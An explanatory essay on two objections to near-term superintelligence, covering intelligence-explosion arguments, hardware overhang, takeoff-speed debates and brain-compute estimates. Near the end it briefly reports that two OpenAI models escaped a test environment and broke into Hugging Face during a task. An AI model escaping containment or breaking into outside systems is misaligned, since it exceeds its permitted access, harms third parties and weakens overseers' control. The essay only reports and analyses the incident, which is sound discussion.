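# Two common objections to near-term superintelligence: that hardware is not enough, and that slow progress would be unremarkable

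## The two objections and the argument they answer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not meet this definition, and neither does a machine that does everything about as well as an ordinary person. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the name "the Singularity" to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and older ways of predicting the future fail. Arguments that superintelligence and the Singularity are near have long relied mainly on the fact that computers keep getting faster and cheaper.

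People who doubt such arguments often raise one of two objections. The software objection is that a computer as powerful as a brain will not be intelligent unless somebody supplies the right program. The gradualness objection is that AI will improve step by step, so its arrival will be neither surprising nor extraordinary.

### From Good to Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good started the modern discussion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines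 a singularity by the same loop, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. He also wrote that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, which is an early form of the software objection.

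Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave the singularity its name and a date. He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, connections between person and machine so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and on that basis Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that success was thirty years away.

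He expected a sharp break, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that ran such trials much faster again would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He also changed its meaning. Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the Singularity, whereas Kurzweil described a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* describes this definition as vaguer than the earlier ones. In *Response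 to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, past which an outsider has difficulty seeing, rather than to a point where anything becomes infinite. His Singularity lies on a smooth exponential curve, so the objection that progress will be gradual applies much more to Good and Vinge than to him.

### The hardware argument

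The step from fast computers to superintelligence usually goes by quickly. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, slowed it down. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, had just given a talk with Carl Shulman on the reasoning that they found in writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. He set it out roughly like this:

1. Moore's law will lead to cheap computers with the processing power of a human brain, by 2040 for example.
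2. Once such computers are cheap, somebody will need at most 30 years to build human-level AI on them.
3. After human-level AI comes an intelligence explosion.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The argument's conclusion is that an intelligence explosion will happen by 2070. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) gives a version in its abstract that stops at human-level AI. It allows two decades for the software and concludes that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

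These premises are different kinds of statements. Premise 1 extends an industrial trend with decades of data behind it, and premise 3 is Good's loop. Premise 2 is a forecast about inventors, and Moore's law is not about inventors. The "30 years" in premise 2 is a guess, so the date in the conclusion is also a guess. If the true figure were 300 years, 2070 would be wrong by centuries even if premises 1 and 3 were correct.

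Critics have challenged each premise. The neurobiologist Steven Rose, whom John Horgan interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), suspected that the brain also computes at scales above and below the neuron, in which case brain-scale hardware is much further away than premise 1 implies. Others question premise 3 because they doubt that a human-level machine could improve itself quickly. But according to Sandberg, critics usually dispute premise 2, and he named Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers as examples. He included Chalmers even though Chalmers takes the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously.

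People believed premise 2 mostly because they saw ways for raw computing power to substitute for understanding. The Finnish writer Kaj Sotala gave two of them in a list of replies to sceptics. With enough power, researchers might simulate a brain from good enough scans, or they might simulate evolution, which produced the human mind, and let the program search for an intelligent design. Sandberg and Shulman made a more modest case. They looked at what better hardware had done for AI in practice and found real gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, along with larger datasets and a greater number of clever people taking computer science degrees. But the link between hardware and progress was weak in many fields. Sandberg wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparably radical improvement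 in machine intelligence.

### The software objection

Lanier, a computer scientist, put the complaint bluntly around 2000. Kurzweil, writing on the website Edge, quoted him as saying it was "essentially impossible" to get computers to do complex, specific tasks reliably, without crashes or security breaches. By 2011 a milder version was common. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, which expected AI to change everything, remarked that most AI researchers suspected the bottleneck was software.

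The most cited version came that October from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves, in an *MIT Technology Review* article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". In the passages that the blogger Al Fin reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they granted that a singularity might happen one day but disputed the date. They wrote that running today's software faster would not be enough, because a singularity needs smarter software, and writing that "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". They thought science was only beginning to gain this understanding. They also argued that progress would be slow because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories must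 become.

The research group AI Impacts restated the article as a numbered argument, which is easier to test than the original. According to its *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen's argument holds only if, by 2045, nobody has gained a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, found a way to duplicate brains, or created something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

Kurzweil replied that understanding the brain is constrained by the genome, since the brain's design has to fit there. He estimated that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of this design information, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so most of the wiring must repeat a limited number of patterns. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every circuit in the brain is a separate puzzle, but it is a weaker answer to Allen, because even a short design can take people a long time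 to discover.

In *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, the economist Robin Hanson disputed the claim about duplication. Allen and Greaves had written that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, and that neuroscientists who chained simulated neurons together had the same problem. Hanson replied that you need to understand a system to know which details you can leave out, but if you can keep them all, you can copy it without understanding it, much as a music player reproduces a song without any theory of music. His answer requires enormous computing power and very good scans, so the difficulty moves back to the hardware and the microscopes.

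Allen and Greaves had the least to say about the remaining option, building something from scratch. They judged that AI research was far from the goal and not speeding up. AI Impacts commented that nobody can work out from such qualitative claims whether progress will reach a given point by a given year. This gap in their argument mattered, because engineers went on to build large neural networks and train them on data, with no prior theory of human cognition. In October 2026, Jack Clark told the International Monetary Fund that AI systems were better at writing software than the vast majority of the world's software engineers (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and has an interest in the matter, but the evidence on this point is plain enough. Allen and Greaves were right that somebody had to produce new software but wrong about what that would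 require, at least for the abilities machines have reached so far.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a shorter version of the objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He argued that speed alone does not bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He was answering enthusiasts who point out that silicon is much faster than brain tissue. He also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

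Walsh took the dog example from Vinge, who had asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. Vinge, who was not a sceptic, was distinguishing "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind, and warning his readers that they pictured only the weak sort.

The dog is a good argument against the idea that speed is intelligence, but a weaker one than it seems against premise 2. People who believe premise 2 expect cheap machines to lead to new programs, not just faster runs of existing ones. Extra computing power also does more than speed up a learning system, because it allows a bigger network to be trained on more data, and the result is a different system. Walsh himself reports that recent advances in speech and image recognition came largely from bigger datasets and deeper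 networks, both of which need more processing power. He also quotes the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun saying that earlier networks had failed at continuous speech because "they were not big enough".

The effect of faster hardware also depends on the mind being sped up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is sceptical about the predicted dates, conceded in *The Singularity Is Far* that a human who thought at ten thousand times the normal rate would be "a pretty impressive fellow". Such a person would do about 190 years of thinking in a week. So the dog argument loses most of its force once machines reach human level.

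None of these critics thought human-level AI was impossible, but their timelines differed widely. Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years and doubted only runaway growth in intelligence. Allen and Greaves thought people would still be wondering about the Singularity at the end of the century. Aaronson, if forced to guess, would have said many centuries or millennia. Such a spread is to be expected, because the software objection removes the hardware argument's date without providing another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made this point in a comment under Aaronson's post. He agreed that Moore's law was useless for timing AI. But he wrote that a problem nobody knows how to solve feels distant however close the solution is, and that heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years off or impossible even when it was five years off. Many people who made the software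 objection used it to argue confidently that superintelligence was far away, but by itself it supports only wide uncertainty.

### The gradualness objection

The other reply is number 10 in Sotala's (2007) *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*. It says that development towards AI will be gradual and that methods will "pop up to deal with it". Although this objection is less dated than some of the others on the list, Sotala has since added a notice saying that the page is outdated and stays up mainly for its historical value.

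Sotala's answer was that gradual progress up to human level gives no assurance about what comes next. A human-level program could run on more processors. It could copy itself to any machine within reach, knowledge included. It could study and rewrite its own code. He borrowed a scenario in which AIs do the research and double in speed with each generation. The first model takes two years to develop its successor, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. Add the series up and it never passes four years:

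2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

On paper, that is endless generations in the length of a university degree.

Walsh used the same kind of series to reach the opposite result. In his version, each improvement is half the size of the one before. A system that gains half of its original intelligence in the first round, a quarter in the next and an eighth after that can improve forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. Both sums are correct. They differ in whether the time or the gain shrinks with each generation, and neither man had measurements to show which it would be.

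People who object that progress will be "gradual" also tend to conflate three claims: that it will be slow, that it will surprise nobody, and that its results will be ordinary.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects progress to be slow. His keynote at the 2007 Singularity Summit, described in IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, presented the Singularity as a period and not an event. In the 2018 EconTalk episode *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that truly intelligent machines would take much longer than people expect, and that this would give people time to adapt. But slow progress would be manageable only if laws, firms and schools changed at least as fast as the machines.

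The objection depends on progress surprising nobody, though this is seldom stated outright, because people cannot prepare methods for something they do not see coming. But steady progress can still surprise people. Kurzweil thought most people would miss the Singularity because the curve is exponential and they expect a straight line. Something that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, while a person who projects the first year's gain forward in a straight line expects it to grow sixfold. Conversely, a sudden event need not surprise anyone, as with an eclipse, which astronomers can predict to the minute.

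The other objection is that the results of slow progress will be ordinary. Walsh came close to this view when he wrote that if people have to program superhuman machines painfully and by hand, the effects on the economy and society may be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists predict. Aaronson joked that he expected any Singularity to suffer from "frequent outages and terrible customer service". In Yudkowsky's opinion, even Kurzweil had some of this attitude, because he treated future technology as a wonderful product that one buys in a shop. But a slow change can still have large effects. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik expected AI to transform the world through a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society adjust together to incremental advances. The human species also arrived gradually,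 and its effects on other animals have been extraordinary.

Someone can therefore be right about the pace and wrong about the other two claims. The three claims also need different evidence. Test scores over time are evidence about the pace. Surprise can be measured only against forecasts written down beforehand. Judging whether the results are ordinary requires looking at jobs, institutions and daily life.

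Both objections are common. Kurzweil wrote his 2005 book partly to answer the first. In his reply to Allen, which *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) reprints, he recalled critics of his earlier work who said that hardware might be growing exponentially but software was "stuck in the mud". The people quoted here are researchers, executives and essayists, so their writings don't show how often the general public raises either objection.

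### What Vinge had already said

Vinge's 1993 essay contains both objections, together with his answers. He thought it foolish to expect human-level intelligence before there was hardware as powerful as a brain, and he did not expect that intelligence to follow promptly once the hardware existed. Devising the software would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". In that case, self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Shulman and Sandberg list Vinge among those who made the hardware argument, but he accepted the software objection and treated it as a delay. He did not say how long the delay would be, so it is hard to tell how much of his window from 2005 to 2030 he had set aside for it.

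Vinge expected a long and visible approach to the Singularity, but he thought its arrival could still be startling. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, technological unemployment would finally come true, and radical ideas would spread faster and soon seem normal. The Singularity itself would become more prominent "until the notion becomes a commonplace", and he counted this familiarity among the symptoms of its approach. Yet when it came, he wrote, "it may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown", perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they were only tweaking some parameters.

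The idea is now common, at least among people who run technology companies. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune*, collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". The founders of the payments firm Stripe told their investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its foothills. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that this was the moment his circle used to talk about "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way" (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, ABC News, 2026).

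These statements are good evidence that the idea has spread, but they do little to show that the event has happened. Several of the speakers sell AI, and not all the speakers mean the same thing. Stripe's founders had seen a jump in the number of new businesses and in how fast those businesses grew. Clark, who quoted Vinge to the IMF, meant that AI was speeding up science to a pace that people find hard to follow. Both were describing fast change, which is closer to Kurzweil's Singularity than to Vinge's. Vinge had considered fast change without superhuman intellect and did not count it as the Singularity. He thought it would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

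## Whether both objections can be right, and what "slow" means

Sceptics often hold both objections, and each is reasonable separately. But Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that the two are in tension, because the longer the software takes to develop, the more abrupt its arrival is likely to be.

### Early and soft, or late and sharp

The argument needs a reason why software might take so long. *Why early singularities are softer* suggests that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that must happen one after another. The necessary insights are rare, and researchers can't move on from an experiment until they have its results. Adding staff does little to speed up these steps. According to Sandberg, ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand people working on the same problem for ten years, although the total effort is the same.

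If the software is easy, hardware holds AI back, and somebody will write a human-level program as soon as a machine exists that can run it. That machine will be close to the largest that any research project can afford, so there will be little computing power left for more copies. The intelligence explosion can still begin, but at first it will grow only about as fast as hardware does.

Now suppose the software is hard. Hardware passes the level of the brain and keeps improving while the programmers are stuck. The resulting surplus is usually called a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software does. When the programmers succeed, the owners of that hardware can immediately run many copies of the program, or a faster or bigger version of it, so an explosion could follow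 very quickly.

Someone optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and soft Singularity, and a pessimist should expect a late and sharp one. Sandberg thought it was hard to "coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity", but anyone who raises both objections has to argue for one.

Some numbers make this clearer. Take a program that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second, and let hardware double every two years. If programmers finish it in the year when the largest machine offers exactly that much, one copy runs. If they finish it 20 years later, hardware has doubled ten times:

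2¹⁰ = 1,024

By year 20, the largest machine runs 1,024 copies in either case. In the early case, people have had two decades to adjust as the number grew from one copy to two, then four, and so on. In the late case, they go from none to 1,024 in the time it takes to copy a file, and every further two years of delay doubles that jump.

OpenAI used this reasoning in a 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In a passage reprinted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, the company said many of its people thought AGI would be safest if it came soon and took off slowly. One reason was that there would be "less of a compute overhang" if AGI came early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that a ban on large training runs would increase the overhang, because hardware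 would keep accumulating during the ban. There is good reason to check the premises, since these conclusions suit a company that wants to build AGI soon.

### Where the argument is weak

The worked example assumes that the first human-level program needs as little hardware as later ones. Chess suggests that it may need much more. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on a PC processor from 1994. If the first human-level AI is similarly inefficient and needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, the largest machine in the late case can run only one copy.

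That removes the jump on the first day, but not the surplus. Programmers can improve a wasteful program, and each tenfold saving lets ten times as many copies run on the same chips. The takeoff is smooth if people need a decade to find those savings, but not if the AI finds them in a month. Some of the surplus may be unusable, because new software can depend on new kinds of hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* gives the example of chips with large memories, without which certain algorithms may not run.

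The need for training weakens the other half of the argument, the claim that an early arrival is soft. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that people tend to expect training an AI system to take much more computing than running it. Suppose a developer trains the program for several months on a machine that does 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. When training ends, the same machine can run 1,000 copies. The developer can therefore have a large surplus of computing power even if the software was easy to develop and nobody had to wait for it.

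AI Impacts doubts that such a surplus would cause a jump by itself, though copying an AI can make an existing jump larger. Anyone can copy a new audio player to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Similarly, a thousand copies of a new AI would be startling only if the previous AI had been much less capable.

This leads to what I think of as the central difficulty for Shulman and Sandberg: their hardware sits waiting until the software is complete.

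Developers can use software before it is finished. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, made a similar point. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI able to read very fast could quickly learn a great deal from the internet. The commenter asked why such an AI would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The same applies to hardware. If adding more is cheap and improves programs, developers will be using a lot of it long before their programs reach human level, and little will be left unused by then.

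Another participant replied that the right method might not work at all until it suddenly does, but conceded that the sudden success would then need explaining. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an attempt to map these disagreements, offers one explanation, the idea of "missing gears". A copy of a human brain that is 99% finished presumably has far less than 99% of a brain's abilities. If AI is like that, spare hardware really does go unused until the last piece is in place. If AI instead needs dozens of breakthroughs of similar size, each one produces a somewhat better program that uses up some of the spare hardware.

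Superintelligence could therefore arrive late but gradually, provided that the software is hard because it has many parts and those parts are useful before the whole is finished. A sceptic who believes that one deep secret of intelligence is still missing cannot easily also claim that progress will be gradual. Allen and Greaves were close to this sceptic's position, since they thought a science of human cognition had to come first.

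Both objections could also be right if extra hardware helps very little. In a talk on the Singularity, Vinge (2005) offered a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount to software's effectiveness, and a 1,024-fold surplus would add only ten times that amount. Sandberg's serial bottleneck also suggests that extra hardware may help little. If ten thousand researchers can't do ten years' work in one year, a thousand copies of an AI researcher may not be able to either, unless they also think faster and their experiments keep up. But Vinge listed his law among the ways in which the Singularity might never happen, so anyone who relies on it is not predicting a gradual Singularity.

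### What people mean by "slow"

The word "slow" covers very different lengths of time. For Vinge, a soft takeoff lasts years, while a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts quotes, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. A five-year takeoff is therefore soft by Vinge's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

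The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that economists could check. For Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, a takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. To double in four years, output has to grow each year by a factor of

2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19

For output to double in four years, it must grow about 19% a year, against about 3% now. At 3%, output grows by roughly 13% in four years and takes more than 23 years to double. Nobody living through Christiano's "slow takeoff" would find it slow. He used the word to mean only that the world would speed up in stages.

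His expectation has some historical support. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but the industrial revolution did not qualify. Estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, though, and a pattern that held for farms and factories might not hold for software that people can copy.

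Steady growth in AI can also fail Christiano's test, a possibility that *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World output then grows as follows:

| Year | AI | Everything else | Growth in total output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | |
| 1 | 4 | 102 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 105 | 14% |
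| 3 | 64 | 108 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 111 | 113% |

Output doubles within a year without first doubling over any four-year period, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. Yet AI grows at the same rate throughout and is just too small at first to affect the total. If AI doubled only once a year, the takeoff would be slow.

Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, separates how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its effects grow. Laws, habits and the time it takes to build things can delay the effects. He also points out that capabilities could improve very fast without any sudden jump. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in less than three years.

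### Whether a weaker version gives warning

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody should have a very powerful one that is already changing the world. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether this follows.

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but doubted that its effect would be only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, which gave little warning. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. He expected the world economy to stay on its usual trend until a superintelligence abruptly ended it.

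Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because it explains why AI might differ from evolution without showing that AI's effects will be smooth. He also doubted that useful systems would reach the economy in time. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if the remaining delay is bureaucratic.

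Christiano and Yudkowsky both have a point, but they are partly talking about different things. Christiano's argument is strong for abilities that companies can sell, because customers will pay for a product that is nearly as good. It is weaker for an ability that is worthless until it is complete, or one that developers keep inside the company. If Yudkowsky is right about bureaucracy, economic growth is a poor warning sign, since AI could become very capable long before it noticeably raised output.

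They agree on more than this quarrel suggests. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises four views of what happens around the time AI reaches human level:

| | Intelligence explosion? | Sudden jump without self-improvement? | Growth of the economy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, with intermediate doublings of about a year |
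| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles over years or longer |

Of the three, only Yudkowsky expects the sudden jump. Christiano and Hanson agree with the sceptic in not expecting one, but both still expect an economy that nobody alive today would recognise. Doubting the jump is therefore little reason to expect an ordinary future.

### Altman's gentle singularity

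Small steps can add up to a large change because they compound. A technology that improves by 1% a week seems much the same from one week to the next, but it improves by 68% in a year and more than 170-fold in ten years.

Altman built his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* around this idea. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, although people still died of disease and robots were not yet walking the streets. He expected "wonders" to become routine and then the minimum people would accept. People who had been amazed that AI could write a paragraph were already asking when it would write a novel. He thought the Singularity would happen "bit by bit", and that decades later the gradual changes would "have amounted to something big".

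Altman also called progress "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Any exponential curve looks this way from every point on it. Something that doubles every two years will be 32 times its current size in ten years and was 1/32 of that size ten years ago, whether the year is 1960 or 2025. So the curve's looking this way now is not evidence that the takeoff has begun.

Fortune (2025) was only partly right to place him in the slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff camp. Earlier in 2025, he had told Reddit users that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years before (Maginative, *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA*). The essay itself considers AI doing a decade's research in a year, or even in a month. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had similarly preferred a gradual transition but expected the final stages to go quickly. Progress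 could therefore be gradual and still too fast for anyone to keep up with.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Altman's essay passage by passage. He did not dispute that daily life still felt normal, but he thought this would change once superintelligence was built, since being close to building it does not make the world strange. Altman had written that in the most important ways the 2030s might not be wildly different, since people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people did those things in 1000 BC, so by this standard almost nothing has ever changed.

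Zvi mainly objected to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. After earlier inventions, workers moved to new jobs that machines could not do. If AI is better at everything, it will do the new jobs as well. He gave the example of chess, where a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone for a while, until the human stopped adding anything. He also noted that some changes kill the people who would have to adapt.

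This reply is convincing about adaptation, which depends on what AI can eventually do as well as how smoothly it gets there. It is less convincing about speed, because Zvi wrote that the Singularity would go past with a "whoosh" but gave no argument that the curve would stop being smooth. He and Altman could agree on the whole curve and still disagree about whether people will have a place at the end of it.

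In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Journalists disagreed about what he meant. ABC News took the singularity to be the point when AI can improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took it to be when AI surpasses humans.

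Brian Jackson, an analyst Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, did not think the break-in proved this, because the models were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. His standard includes an AI's ability to set its own goals and sustain itself. That is stricter than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which a machine could meet while still following instructions.

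Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, made a more technical objection. A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Making a smarter model takes another training run, which people have to start. Riemer and Peter are right that such a model does not rewrite itself as it runs, but Good's intelligence explosion never required that. A model with fixed settings can still help design its successor. The important question is how much of that work machines do, and a break-in at another company is poor evidence either way.

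Altman's announcement is hard to test because he describes gradual progress, and a smooth curve has no obvious point at which the Singularity starts. Vinge had already written in 2005 that even the beginning and end of a soft takeoff might be "a matter of debate".

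## Brain-scale computing: estimates of the brain and simulations of it

Unlike Altman's smooth curve, the hardware argument came with dates. In the 1990s its supporters estimated how much computing a human brain does, then extended the trend in computer speed to predict the year when computers would match it. Those years have passed. Neuroscientists have also spent two decades trying to simulate brains on computers, and their work provides evidence about what happens when people have the hardware but lack the program.

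### How much computing a brain does

The obvious method is to count the brain's parts and multiply. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, a synapse being the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. He also assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second and that each signal holds 5 bits of information:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

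Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second, counting each bit as one operation. The method assumes that a computer has to reproduce every signal. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. A computer might be able to treat such a group as one unit.

The firing rate is the weakest number in Bostrom's calculation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives typical averages of 0.5 to 4 signals a second for neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus, with higher rates during tasks. Using those averages lowers the result to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶.

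The roboticist Moravec started from the retina instead of counting signals, because engineers already had programs that do part of the retina's job, such as picking out edges in an image. He estimated that a program needs about 10⁹ operations a second to keep up with a retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times bigger, which gives 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain, or about 1,000 for each neuron.

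This assumes that the program does everything the retina does, and that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina. Bostrom thought the second assumption was safe because evolution has presumably optimised edge detection more than abstract thought, so the cortex should be less efficient than the retina. In 2005 he added that a similar calculation from the early stages of hearing had also given 10¹⁴.

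But the lower estimate, 10¹⁴ operations a second, assumes more progress in software than the higher ones do. To run a brain at that speed, programmers must replace each group of about 1,000 neurons with a simpler module that does the same job, so they must know what each group does. Bostrom pointed out that if people can't build such modules before they build a whole brain, the reduction in computing will come only after human-level AI exists.

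In his 2005 book, Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶, which he considered conservative. According to the AI researcher Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil expected computers to reach the power of a brain around 2020, about ten years before human-level AI. He expected this gap because he thought people could develop the software only once they had fast enough machines.

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the most thorough review, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The first two, described above, are modelling the brain's mechanisms and scaling up from a part that engineers can already imitate. The third is based on the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information, which means that a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits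 a second. The fourth, which he discussed only briefly, is based on how much information the brain moves around.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%, and found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. That range spans a factor of 10,000, or about 20 years of progress if computers double in speed every 18 months.

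Carlsmith's experts disagreed partly because they started from different defaults. Some started from simple models of neurons that had already had some success and wanted strong reasons to add any detail, while others started from the full biology of the cell and wanted strong reasons to leave anything out. No experiment has settled this, so Steven Rose's suspicion that the brain also computes below the level of the neuron has not been ruled out. Carlsmith also stressed that his figures estimate how much computing power would be enough. A program that works differently from a brain might need much less.

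### The machines arrived on time

When Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Supercomputers had to double in speed about six times to reach Moravec's figure and 16 times to reach 10¹⁷. Allowing 12 to 18 months per doubling, Bostrom predicted the low figure for 2004 to 2008 and the high one for 2015 to 2024. The TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a standard set of equations, gives these dates:

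| Estimate of the brain (operations per second) | Whose estimate | First supercomputer to pass it | Year |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | Blue Gene/L | 2005 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith | Roadrunner | 2008 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | K computer | 2011 |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom | Summit | 2018 |

Both of his predictions were right. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) made the slightly bolder prediction that supercomputers would reach the upper figure before 2019, which was also right.

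Single chips took longer. According to Carlsmith, an Nvidia V100, which does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, cost $10,000 in 2020. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers. The TOP500 test uses more precise 64-bit numbers, but Bostrom allowed only 5 bits per signal, so 16 should be plenty. The hardware argument, as Sandberg set it out, gave 2040 as an example of a date by which cheap brain-scale computers would arrive. By Carlsmith's best guess at the computing power needed, they arrived in 2022, 18 years before that date.

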